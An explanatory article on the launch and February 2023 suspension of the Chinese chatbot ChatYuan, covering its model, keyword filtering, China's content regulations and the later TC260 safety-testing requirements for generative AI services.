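# The suspension of the Chinese chatbot ChatYuan in February 2023

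## What ChatYuan was and the controls in force when it launched

ChatYuan, a Chinese-language chatbot from a small company in Hangzhou, opened to the public on 3 February 2023 and became known as China's first answer to ChatGPT. Within a week it was offline, and screenshots of its answers to political questions were circulating on the internet.

ChatYuan's developer, Yuanyu Intelligence (元语智能), which uses the English name ClueAI, promised a bot that could answer questions in fields from law to health and help people write, Taiwan News reported. The launch came about a month before the planned launch of a chatbot by a much larger rival, the Chinese search company Baidu, which was reportedly aiming for March, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023).

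ClueAI had close ties to CLUE, a set of shared tests (benchmarks) for Chinese language models. Before ChatYuan, the company published a model called PromptCLUE. The model's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *PromptCLUE*, shows that the online demo ran on the CLUE project's website and directs readers to the project's GitHub account for a dataset of Chinese prompts. CLUE also had some standing among other researchers. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* records that researchers at Tsinghua University used CLUE datasets to support their claim that their own model beat Baidu's ERNIE Titan 3.0 in Chinese.

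The founders are harder to identify. The documentation credits Xuanwei Zhang and Liang Xu with PromptCLUE, but that doesn't show they were founders. Freedom House's *Beijing’s impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba “golden shares”* (2023) quotes ChatYuan's founder without giving a name.

### The model

PromptCLUE uses T5, a neural network design that treats every language task as turning input text into output text. In one of ClueAI's examples, the input is the words "sentiment analysis", the sentence "this looks all right, but actually I don't like it" and a choice of labels, and the output is "negative". In another, the input is a headline and the output is an article. Conversation works the same way, with a question as the input and a reply as the output.

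ClueAI first trained PromptCLUE on hundreds of gigabytes of Chinese text, for a million steps. Over those steps the network processed about 1.5 trillion tokens (a token is a character, a word or a piece of one). The company then added on the order of a hundred million worked examples from 16 types of task, and mixed some of them into the earlier stage as well, so that the model would forget less when it moved from one task to the next. The larger version has 770 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It scored 93 out of 100 at correcting errors in text but only 27 at answering questions, the lowest of its scores for writing tasks. (That score measures overlap with a reference answer, so it also punishes a correct reply in different words.)

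The first ChatYuan model was this larger PromptCLUE, further trained on hundreds of millions of dialogue pairs, according to PromptLayer's *ChatYuan-large-v1*, a software vendor's catalogue entry. The weights in ClueAI's own *ChatYuan-large-v1* take up 3.13 gigabytes, or roughly 780 million parameters at four bytes each, which is consistent with the larger PromptCLUE's size.

ClueAI published those weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, before it launched the service. The upload history of ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v1-paddle* (2023), a version for Baidu's PaddlePaddle software, begins on 17 January 2023, 17 days before the public launch. ChatYuan was therefore an open-weights model, which anyone could download and run without ClueAI's service or whatever filters ClueAI had put around it.

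The public service may not have used the same model as the open release. DataFunSummit's *ChatGPT Technology, Domesticization Attempts, and Open‑Source Large Models*, a summary of a talk by ChatYuan's makers, gives 770 million parameters for the open release but 10 billion for the online version. The summary is second-hand and undated, so it doesn't establish which model was running on 3 February. But anyone who reruns the open weights to check the screenshots may be testing a much smaller model than the one that produced them.

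Either way, ChatYuan was small for its time. Tsinghua's GLM-130B had 130 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion and ERNIE Titan 3.0 had 260 billion. GPT-3 was more than 200 times the size of the open ChatYuan model and about 17 times the reported size of the online one. According to DataFunSummit, ChatYuan's makers said it was one to two years behind ChatGPT.

### Why nobody could list its answers in advance

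A model like this does not look answers up. The network takes in the question and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, according to how well that token would begin the reply. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the reply. It runs the network again for each further token until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

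*T* is the "temperature", and raising it increases the chance of drawing a less likely token. PromptLayer gives 0.7 for ChatYuan. Suppose three tokens have chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, their chances become about 69, 26 and 5 per cent. The least likely token is still drawn about one time in twenty, and every later token then has to follow on from it. ClueAI's sample code for PromptCLUE can also exclude unlikely tokens by drawing only from the most likely ones that together reach 60 per cent. With random drawing switched off, the same code tracks four candidate replies at once and returns the best. The same question then always gets the same answer, though a slight rewording may change it.

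PromptLayer gives a length limit of 250 tokens. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each step, a single question would have 2²⁵⁰ possible replies, a 76-digit number, and users can word a question however they like. So a chatbot's maker can't read every answer beforehand, but it can test a sample of questions, train the model towards some replies and away from others, and filter inputs and outputs.

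PromptCLUE's output could stray far from its input. In one of ClueAI's own examples, the model was given only a headline about a gas pipeline explosion in Russia and wrote a dispatch in the style of the state news agency Xinhua, adding a Moscow dateline, a reporter's name and a death toll of at least 20, none of which were in the headline.

Training can also teach a model to refuse questions, either by declining to answer or by changing the subject. The first ChatYuan model probably had little or no such training. Alibaba Cloud lists the ability to refuse dangerous or harmful questions as new in the second version, and the upload history of ClueAI's *ChatYuan-large-v2* (2023) begins only on 23 March. If the February service ran on the first version or something close to it, it relied mostly on software outside the model to avoid politically risky answers.

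### Content law, keyword filters and platforms

China's basic list of forbidden online content dates from 2000, when the State Council issued its measures on internet information services. Article 15 lists nine kinds, including content that endangers national security, subverts state power, harms the honour and interests of the state, or spreads rumours and disturbs social order. Article 16 requires a company that finds such content on its site to stop transmitting it at once, keep a record and report it.

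The categories are broad, and companies are largely responsible for turning them into rules a computer can apply. According to Freedom House, the government and the Communist Party issue extensive rules, but each technology company keeps its own blacklist. Companies usually use a keyword filter, software that blocks a question or an answer if it contains a listed word or phrase. For example, in 2022 Baidu's image generator ERNIE-ViLG would not produce pictures of Tiananmen Square or Chinese leaders, and it rejected terms such as "revolution" and "climb walls", a common phrase for getting around internet blocks.

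ClueAI planned to work in the same way. Its founder told reporters that ChatYuan would "filter certain keywords", with more layers of review than people might expect overseas. It is unclear from the quotation which words the filter covered and whether it checked questions, answers or both.

Keyword filters work poorly for chatbots because they match strings of characters rather than meaning. Someone can ask whether now is a good time to buy a flat and get a bleak assessment of the national economy without a listed word appearing in the question or the answer. A longer list catches more of these exchanges but also blocks more harmless conversation. On a social network, human moderators can catch some of what the filter misses, whereas a chatbot writes new text for each user and shows it within seconds. Freedom House made much the same point that February, warning that "even a nominally censored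 chatbot could produce unpredictable results".

ChatYuan was also subject to platform control. It ran as a mini-program, a small app inside Tencent's WeChat, and Tencent can suspend any mini-program it hosts. In December 2022 Tencent removed the mini-programs that local developers had built to give people unofficial access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in China. Deng reported in *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform* that a search for "ChatGPT" in WeChat no longer returned any mini-programs. One of them showed a notice that it had suspended service because its content fell outside "the scope of the platform's open service". The developers' ordinary WeChat accounts stayed up.

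That wording points to Tencent's own terms rather than any law, and Tencent declined to elaborate. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'... Concerns Over Criticism Like "Lifelong Rule"* cites an unnamed source who dated the block to 12 December and said that Tencent was following a directive from the authorities. An unnamed source is thin evidence, but the notice is also little help in determining who made the decision, because users would have seen the same wording whether an official had ordered the block or Tencent had acted on its own out of caution.

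Apple's removal of Damus, a social media app that let people post without giving a name or phone number, is better documented. Apple removed the app from its Chinese app store two days after it became available, at the demand of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content. The demand is publicly known because Damus posted a copy of the notice, Freedom House reports. Damus posted it on 2 February 2023, the day before ChatYuan launched.

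### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

ClueAI also faced a new regulation, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, China's rules on AI-generated content. They had come into force on 10 January, a week before the ChatYuan weights appeared and 24 days before the launch. The broader rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, followed only in August. The original worry behind the Provisions was face-swapping and voice imitation, according to 段, 蔡 and colleagues (2023) in *从 ChatGPT看生成式 AI的合规挑战与应对*, a law-firm note on ChatGPT and compliance. The lawyers had no doubt that the rules also covered services like ChatGPT. Article 23 of the official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), supports this reading by listing question-and-answer dialogue among the technologies covered.

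A chatbot company's central duty is in Article 10. The provider, meaning the company that offers the service, must review what users type and what the system generates, by technical means or by hand. It must keep logs, and a library of features for recognising illegal and "undesirable" information, which in practice would include a keyword list. When it finds such information, it must deal with it, report it to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Article 4 requires the "correct political direction". Article 6 bars the use of these services to endanger national security, damage the country's image or disturb economic and social order. It also forbids providers and users to produce fake news, a rule that PromptCLUE's pipeline dispatch might have broken.

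The provider must also verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number, under Article 9. Article 16 requires it to mark generated content by technical means, and Article 17 requires it to add a visible label where a conversational service could mislead the public.

Two further duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The Provisions do not define the phrase, but it seems to cover a chatbot that discusses any topic with any WeChat user. Article 19 requires algorithm filing, in which the provider registers the algorithm's details with the CAC and then displays the filing number. Article 20 requires a security assessment, a review of the service's risks, when a provider develops and launches a new product or function of this kind.

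Article 13 requires app stores and similar distributors to check an app's assessment and filing. If the app breaks the rules, they must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. The article does not mention mini-programs by name, but WeChat distributes them much as an app store does. Under Article 21, authorities that find a relatively large information security risk can require the provider to stop registering users or to suspend the service until it has fixed the problem.

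It is not known whether ClueAI had filed its algorithm or carried out a security assessment by 3 February. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) explained later that year that the filing duty falls on both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies the underlying model, so ClueAI probably had to file as both. But a missing filing would not by itself have put ClueAI in breach. Article 19 uses the procedure in an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, which allows ten working days from the start of the service, as 段 and colleagues point out. Counting from 3 February, the deadline was 17 February, by which time ChatYuan was already offline. The deadline would have been earlier if ClueAI had opened the bot to some users before the official launch. Article 20, however, ties the security assessment to the launch itself and mentions no grace period.

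An outsider also could not have looked up the filing at the time. According to Latham & Watkins (2023), the CAC did not publish its first list of filed deep synthesis algorithms until June 2023, more than four months after ChatYuan went down.

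## The launch, the political answers and the suspension

Taiwan News and Global Voices both report that ChatYuan launched publicly on Friday 3 February 2023 and went offline within a week, but they give different days for this.

| Date (2023) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | ClueAI starts uploading a version of the model's weights | ClueAI |
| 3 February | Public launch | Taiwan News, Global Voices |
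| 6 February | Suspension, if it came three days after the launch | Taiwan News |
| 9 February | Suspension notice appears, six days after the launch | Global Voices |
| Soon afterwards | A "system maintenance" message promises a return | Global Voices |
| 13 February | Expected return of the service | Taiwan News, citing a Hong Kong outlet |
| 23 March | ClueAI uploads version 2 | ClueAI |

The better date for the notice is 9 February, because Global Voices gives a calendar date and Taiwan News gives only a number of days. The Asia Business Daily's *Between Technological Competition and Information Censorship... AI Chatbot Dilemma Facing China* also gives three days, but it describes the same answers as Taiwan News and may be based on the same coverage. Both dates could be right if the bot stopped working on the Monday and the notice went up on the Thursday, though neither Global Voices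 nor Taiwan News describes this gap.

*ChatGPT has grabbed headlines but developing a Chinese competitor will face censorship*, a South China Morning Post story by Jiang and Feng, puts the WeChat launch in January and the suspension "last week". The January date may refer to the release of the weights, or to a quiet opening before the official one. The Korea Times' reprint, *ChatGPT grabs headlines but Chinese competitor to face censorship* (2023), is dated Wednesday 22 February. If the reporters wrote the story the week before the reprint, "last week" meant 6 to 12 February, which fits either date. If they wrote it the same week as the reprint, it meant 13 to 19 February, which would make sense only if the bot had come back and gone down again.

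It is unclear whether ChatYuan ever came back. Taiwan News reported that the company declined to comment on the suspension, and no report confirms a return on 13 February. Freedom House wrote later that month that ChatYuan "has been running" inside WeChat, but this is weak evidence of a return because it didn't mention the suspension.

### Who issued the notice

Taiwan News translates the reason in the notice as "violation of relevant regulations". TheLowDown, a technology newsletter, gives it as "suspected violation of laws and regulations", which would make it an allegation rather than a finding. Neither version names a law or identifies who found the violation.

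The notice probably came from Tencent. Later in February, Feng, in *ChatGPT ban*, found that a WeChat mini-program called ChatGPTRobot was suspended for "violating relevant laws and regulations". CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023) reported the same reason for another app, AIGC Chat Robot, again with no law specified. When apps from different developers on one platform all show nearly the same sentence, the platform most likely wrote it. (The mini-program notice that Deng had reported in December used a different formula, about the scope of the platform's service, so Tencent seems to have had more than one to choose from.)

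As with the removals in December, the notice doesn't settle who made the decision.

In the full text of Jiang and Feng's story, reprinted in Communications Today's *Can China develop a ChatGPT rival?*, the suspension came after "authorities" said that such products needed more scrutiny of their content. Jiang and Feng name no agency, quote no order, and leave unclear whether the authorities had spoken to ClueAI, to Tencent or to the industry in general. Al Jazeera's *China wants AI to rival ChatGPT. Censorship makes that tricky* reports instead that the company suspended its own chatbot. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because an official could have raised a concern, Tencent could have acted on it, and the company could have presented the result as its own decision.

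The "system maintenance" message reads more like ClueAI's work, since it said the service would be restored shortly. A startup with a new product had an obvious reason to cite maintenance rather than a violation of the law.

### The screenshots

All the political answers attributed to ChatYuan come from screenshots rather than logs. A screenshot doesn't show what the user typed earlier in the conversation or how many times they asked before getting the reply they posted, and anyone can fake one. Because the software generates text partly at random, even a genuine screenshot shows only one of the possible replies to a question.

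The answer about the economy spread furthest. It opens with the positive effects of the "new normal", the Party's phrase for an era of slower growth. It then lists structural problems, including weak investment, weak export growth, a severe property bubble, pollution and pressure on jobs, and ends by concluding that the outlook for the Chinese economy is not optimistic. Global Voices reports that a Twitter user, @dbezuqun, reposted it with the comment "An AI that does not lie can't pass the political test".

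Some details of the Chinese text are lost in the English translation. The Chinese lists the severe property bubble twice, which is a typical slip for a small language model and a mild reason to think the answer is genuine. It also introduces its conclusion with "our analysis is that", a phrase from brokers' reports and financial commentary, so the model may well have picked up the pessimism in its answer from text published legally in China. The version Global Voices printed is in traditional characters, whereas mainland software normally writes simplified ones, so someone probably converted or retyped the answer.

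Translation also changed how harsh the answer sounded. Taiwan News translated the Chinese phrase *bu rong leguan* as "absolutely no room for optimism". It is a stock expression that commentators use for anything from exports to air quality, and Global Voices' "not optimistic" is closer to its ordinary force. Global Voices still described the answer as negative enough to break the propaganda guideline that media should promote "positive energy" and tell good stories about China.

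The answer about Ukraine clashed more directly with official language. According to Taiwan News, a screenshot showed ChatYuan calling Russia's military action a war of aggression. Chinese officials spoke of the "Ukraine crisis" and avoided the word "invasion", and The Asia Business Daily notes that the answer contradicted a government that had generally supported Russia. Neither outlet says who first posted the screenshot or gives the user's exact question. The wording matters because a chatbot asked "why did Russia launch a war of aggression?" may repeat the user's own phrase.

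The screenshot about Xi Jinping's leadership and unlimited terms in office appears in a list of offending answers, although ChatYuan praised him in it. The bot called Xi "a great leader, a reformist, being open-minded, and valuing innovation" and said that his Chinese dream promoted world peace. Taiwan News wrote that some of the bot's answers blatantly contradicted state propaganda on Xi's grip on power, but the only answer about him that it quotes is flattering. Its caption credits the picture to the internet and doesn't name a user.

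@CDTChinese, the Chinese-language account of the news site China Digital Times, got a different result. According to Global Voices, it asked the bot how it would comment on Xi and received the message "Your entry contains rule-breaking terms, please re-enter". ClueAI may have added Xi's name to its filter after the first few days, or the user who got the praise may have referred to him in a way the filter didn't recognise, or may have been running the open weights with no filter. Without times on the pictures, there is no way to choose between these explanations for the difference.

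Protesters against China's zero-COVID policy had used the slogan "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to freedom". In the last screenshot, a user asks ChatYuan, "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to what?", and it answers "Yes to virus". Global Voices treats this as nonsense caused by censorship, but an uncensored model could have given the same answer, because the question calls for a contrast with PCR tests and the word "virus" often appears near "PCR test". If anything, the exchange suggests a gap in the censorship, because a lightly edited protest slogan reached the model.

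### What a filter would catch

Together, the screenshots are consistent with a keyword filter that checked questions before they reached the model. This is an inference, since ClueAI hasn't published its filter.

For the question from @CDTChinese, the software compares the user's text with a list, finds "Xi Jinping" and returns a fixed error message. The model never runs, so whether it would have praised or criticised Xi makes no difference. The message supports this reading because it refers to "your entry" and prompts the user to type something else, so the problem lay in the question.

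Suppose someone asks how the Chinese economy is doing. "China" and "economy" can't be on the list, or the bot would be useless for business questions, so the question goes through and the model writes a reply. Even if a second filter checks the reply, it finds "property bubble", "investment" and "employment pressure", which all appear in Chinese newspapers every day. The problem is the reply's overall judgement, which no single word on the list expresses.

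The Ukraine answer is slightly different because a filter could match the phrase "war of aggression". But that is also the standard Chinese description of Japan's war against China, so blocking it would stop the bot from answering school history questions in the officially approved way. A company would need a rule that blocked the phrase only in connection with Russia, and then more rules for other countries and synonyms.

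ClueAI's founder, Xu Liang, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. (He is presumably the Liang Xu credited in the documentation for ChatYuan's predecessor.) He told Jiang and Feng, "We need more layers of filtering and processing in terms of text review", and said that the company would bring in human moderators. Jiang and Feng don't explain whether the moderators would check answers before users saw them, which would make the chatbot very slow, or only review conversations afterwards.

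Weibo users had been joking about much the same thing, and Global Voices collected two of their comments. One user expected a machine and then a person to check every question before it reached the AI, and both to check every answer on the way back. Another guessed that a Chinese product as good as ChatGPT would need 5,000 reviewers, ten times the number of people who worked at OpenAI. What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China* quotes a more pessimistic commenter, who thought a Chinese ChatGPT was impossible because "too many words are sensitive".

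### Why the bot went down

No authority is known to have given a public reason for suspending ChatYuan. Most coverage assumed that its political answers were to blame. TheLowDown showed one of them and wrote that the reason was "not hard to figure out". The timing supports this, as does precedent, since Tencent had pulled two chatbots from its QQ messaging app in 2017 after they reportedly made unpatriotic remarks. The best evidence is the report by Jiang and Feng, which says that the authorities were concerned about content and that the founder's remedy was to review text more. This makes content a likely reason for the suspension, but the report describes a concern about "such products" in general and does not show that anyone in authority had seen the answer about the property bubble.

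According to Al Jazeera, the company's lead developer insisted to the Washington Post that the suspension was simply due to technical errors. This explanation fits the maintenance message, but it doesn't fit a notice about violations or Xu's own comments on filtering. Xu also told the Washington Post that Baidu's coming chatbot would probably be suspended soon after its launch, according to The Asia Business Daily. He would have had little reason to expect that if he thought ChatYuan had only suffered a technical fault.

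Missing registration is a third possibility, which the phrase "laws and regulations" could cover. ClueAI may have launched ChatYuan without the security assessment that the Deep Synthesis Provisions required. If Jiang and Feng are right that it launched in January, the ten working days allowed for the algorithm filing could have run out in early February, close to the suspension.

No report says that this is what happened, however. A later case was explicitly about registration. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told the developers that their apps lacked the permits required to operate in China, and referred them to the Deep Synthesis Provisions by name, according to Han Kun Law Offices. ChatYuan's notice was less specific, but it was written for users rather than developers, and ClueAI may have received a fuller explanation in private.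 Still, the expected return on 13 February counts somewhat against a registration problem, since four days would have been very little time to complete a security assessment and a filing.

Finally, ChatYuan's suspension may have been part of a wider attempt to cool excitement about chatbots. On 9 February, the day Global Voices gives for the notice, various accounts reported that Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, had started censoring listings for ChatGPT registration services. What's on Weibo adds that related services were no longer available on WeChat, which hosted ChatYuan. Freedom House dates the disappearance of these services from search results to around 10 February. Also on the 9th, the state-run Securities Times warned investors that ChatGPT-related shares were overheated.

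The date of the suspension is disputed. If ChatYuan went down on 6 February, before the sweep was reported, the sweep is a poor explanation. If it went down on the 9th, the timing is striking, but ChatYuan was still an odd target, because the sellers on Taobao were offering accounts for a foreign service, while ClueAI was running its own Chinese model.

Enforcement against the ChatGPT services was also patchy. When Feng checked WeChat later in February, some services had gone, but two operators had told their users to move to new accounts, which still worked. The operator of another surviving service said that regulators had asked it not to talk to the media. This came just as reports emerged of an official order to technology companies about ChatGPT. The request shows that regulators were taking an interest in these services by then, but not that they were behind the events of 9 February.

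The explanations can overlap. Concern about what chatbots might say would be a reason for both a sweep and ChatYuan's suspension, and a missing filing would be a convenient legal ground for either. On the available evidence, concern about content is the most probable cause. These particular screenshots could plausibly have led to the suspension, but nobody has established that they did.

### What survived the suspension

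The suspension closed the WeChat service, but the model remained available. ClueAI's first ChatYuan release was still on Hugging Face for anyone to download more than a year after its files were last changed. Microsoft Azure's *clueai-chatyuan-large-v1* (2023) lists the same model in Microsoft's cloud catalogue and was updated in May 2023, three months after the WeChat service went down. A hobbyist later got the model running on Huawei's Ascend chips, using software from late 2025. *ChatYuan-large on Ascend NPU*, by weixin_72661020, gives the instructions and links to a copy of the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. So whoever suspended the mini-program either didn't try to remove the weights or didn't succeed.

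ClueAI uploaded version 2 of ChatYuan on 23 March, six weeks after the notice. Alibaba Cloud, which offered the model to developers through its platform, says it uses the same technical approach as version 1, with better training data and more use of human feedback. Version 2 could write basic code, produce tables and converse in English as well as Chinese. A compressed version needed about 400 megabytes of memory, little enough to run on a phone.

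Version 2 was also trained to refuse some "dangerous, harmful" questions. It's unclear whether this was a response to the February suspension, because Alibaba Cloud doesn't mention politics. The phrase could refer to requests about weapons or self-harm, which developers everywhere were training their models to refuse. It could also cover politics, because Chinese regulators use "harmful information" broadly. Either way, the training put the control in the model itself. A keyword filter stays on the company's servers, while a trained refusal is part of every downloaded copy, at least until someone trains it away.

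Xu told Jiang and Feng that ChatYuan was built on models with more than 10 billion parameters, which agrees with the figure from the makers' talk, and that a version with more than 100 billion would follow. He estimated that the existing bot could meet up to 70 per cent of users' requests, against 90 per cent for ChatGPT. ClueAI's next known model, ChatYuan-7B, was much smaller than the one he had promised, with about 7 billion parameters. ClueAI built it on LLaMA-7B, a model from the American company Meta. It trained LLaMA on another 50 billion tokens of Chinese text, then on hundreds of kinds of task, and finally on data from human feedback.

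Meta's licence restricted redistribution, so ClueAI published only the differences between its own weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain the original LLaMA weights and add the differences to them to get a working ChatYuan. The public record of the company's work on the chatbot becomes sparser after that. The last edit to the version 2 files was a change to the documentation on 24 July 2023.

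## The generative AI rules that followed

On 22 February 2023, about two weeks after ChatYuan went offline, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. A news agency summary published by ThePrint, *China restrains big tech companies from offering ChatGPT services to public*, lists Tencent and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, among the companies that received the order. They could not offer ChatGPT directly or through third parties, and technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own.

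According to the summary, pressure from regulators had led Tencent to suspend several mini-programs that advertised ChatGPT, whether or not they had any connection to it. Suspensions that broad could also have included a Chinese model, though the summary doesn't mention ChatYuan.

An executive at one large company told Nikkei that it would have avoided ChatGPT even without an order, because some users would inevitably ask political questions and the platform would be held responsible for the replies. The rules that followed made providers legally responsible for their chatbots' output.

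### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Ye (2023), in the Reuters report *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, discussed the draft in the context of the boom in investment and public interest that followed ChatGPT's release. The public had until 10 May to comment, according to Sun and Zeng in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The CAC approved the final text only 13 days later, on 23 May, as its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* records. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

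The comparison below uses English translations of the draft and final rules. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which includes the Chinese text. The final text comes from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

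| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Generated content must reflect them (Art. 4) | Anyone providing or using a service must uphold them (Art. 4) | Slightly softer |
| Banned content | Includes false information and content that may upset economic or social order (Art. 4) | Omits economic order; adds harm to the nation's image and to social stability (Art. 4) | Mixed |
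| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy, depending on the type of service (Art. 4) | Softer |
| After a bad answer | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) | Deadline dropped, reporting added |
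| Services not offered to the public | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt (Art. 2) | Softer |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to influence public opinion (Art. 17) | Softer |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) | Softer |
| Services from abroad | No separate article | The CAC can have them blocked if they break the rules (Art. 20) | Added |

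The draft set requirements that no maker of a language model could meet. No company can guarantee "true and accurate" output from a model that makes up a death toll from a headline, as ChatYuan's predecessor did. Retraining can't rule out a repeat either, because a bad answer usually keeps some small probability. The final text instead requires companies to make an effort and correct problems. But it also requires them to report their chatbots' illegal answers to the authorities, which a startup might well fear more than the draft's three-month deadline.

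Some of the softening had no practical effect because the Deep Synthesis Provisions remained in force. The final text in July dropped the draft's requirement that providers check users' real identities, but the older rules already required this. It also dropped the ban on content that may upset economic order, which would have fitted ChatYuan's gloomy answer about the economy. However, the older rules still prohibit using these services to disturb economic order, and "harming the nation's image" is broad enough to cover the same answer.

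The exemption for services not offered to the public mattered more to laboratories and to companies using AI internally. In Huang and colleagues' English translation, the draft applied to research and development itself. The Chinese can also be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service, and the final text removed this ambiguity. ClueAI's WeChat service would have been covered under either reading. Calling it a test version would not necessarily have exempted it, since Han Kun Law Offices warned that a trial with enough users may count as a public service. It is less clear whether the rules would have covered the published weights. The Interim Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface, and don't mention files that people download and run themselves.

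Article 17 requires security assessments and algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Lawyers at Han Kun advised reading this category broadly, citing rules from 2018 whose examples include forums, chat rooms and mini-programs. ChatYuan was a mini-program. The 2018 rules also require a new assessment when the spread of harmful information shows that existing safeguards are inadequate, so the screenshots could have triggered one. Algorithm filing usually took two to three months in 2023, against a legal limit of thirty working days.

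The reason the rules became softer is not documented. One plausible reason is that the CAC drafted them alone, while the signatories of the final version included the state planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which want China to have an AI industry. The draft already supported Chinese innovation in algorithms, and the final text extended that support to chips and shared training data. But it kept the central rule that the provider bears a content producer's responsibility for whatever the model generates.

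### How providers test political content

The Interim Measures don't explain how a company should show that its chatbot upholds core socialist values. In 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set a test for this in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Providers assess their service against the document and submit the results when they file the service with the regulator.

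The document lists 31 risks in five groups and recommends a minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None set | 20 |
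| Failures in specialised services, such as medical information | 2 | None set | 20 |

Most of the political risks are in the first group. It covers subversion of state power, harm to national security or the state's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. The whole keyword list should contain at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it every week.

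The provider also builds three banks of questions:

- **Content questions.** The bank should hold at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 at random for each of three checks, by human reviewers, by keywords and by a classification model (software trained to recognise risky text). In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
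- **Questions to refuse.** There must be at least 500, covering the first two groups of risks. The provider draws at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.
- **Questions to answer.** There should be at least 500 of these too, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. Of at least 300 drawn, the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

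Because of the last bank, a company can't pass by the easiest method, which is having its chatbot decline every question that mentions China.

ClueAI's approach in February 2023 would have done especially poorly on the content questions. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a keyword filter around the model would not improve the score. The first ChatYuan model probably had little or no training in refusal. The document also requires a service built on another company's model to use one filed with the regulator. ChatYuan-7B, built on Meta's LLaMA, would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

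The company writes the questions and may mark its own answers, which is an obvious weakness. At least three senior people must sign an in-house report, so someone is accountable, but two companies with equally restricted models could still get different scores if one writes easier questions.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks and the same pass and refusal rates. The 90 per cent rule is in the main text, but the standard moves the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks to an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspending a user who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the new standard lets each provider set the number.

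It also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device, which must have a built-in safety module with a keyword list that updates when the device goes online. A phone maker shipping something like the compressed version of ChatYuan would have to include this module, but a hobbyist who downloads only the model's weights would not get one.

### ChatYuan's answers under the test

Suppose a provider had put ChatYuan's two best-known answers through this exam.

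A question about the prospects of the Chinese economy is not obviously extreme, so the model should answer it. The reviewer then compares the answer with the 31 risks, none of which is pessimism. The closest are harm to the image of the state and false and harmful information, but the answer's points about investment, exports and property were ordinary subjects in the Chinese press. A keyword check would probably pass the answer, although companies keep their keyword lists private. A reviewer who applies the wording literally should pass it too, but a nervous one might decide that "not optimistic" harms the country's image.

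The answer calling Russia's action a war of aggression is harder to classify, because no listed risk covers disagreement with Chinese foreign policy. A reviewer would have to treat it as damage to national interests or as other content prohibited by law. Alternatively, the provider could decide that the chatbot should not discuss the war and put the question in the refusal bank. Any answer would then be a failure, even one in official language. The outcome might depend on the user's exact question, which is unknown. A question that already contained the phrase "war of aggression" would be a more natural candidate for refusal.

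ChatYuan could pass the exam even if the reviewer failed both answers, because up to 100 answers may fail in a sample of 1,000 content questions. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 50 concern national security and the state's image, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could get them all wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test is stricter, allowing 15 failures in a sample of 300.

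Article 14 of the Interim Measures applies to each illegal answer that the provider discovers after launch, with no allowance for a small error rate. A chatbot that passed its pre-launch test with 95 per cent could still get its maker into trouble if a screenshot of one illegal answer were widely shared.

### Enforcement and newer rules

In the best-known early removal, an app store took down nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures were in force. The removal was about permits. In its notice, the store mentioned a licence from the industry ministry and did not accuse the apps of giving any particular answer.

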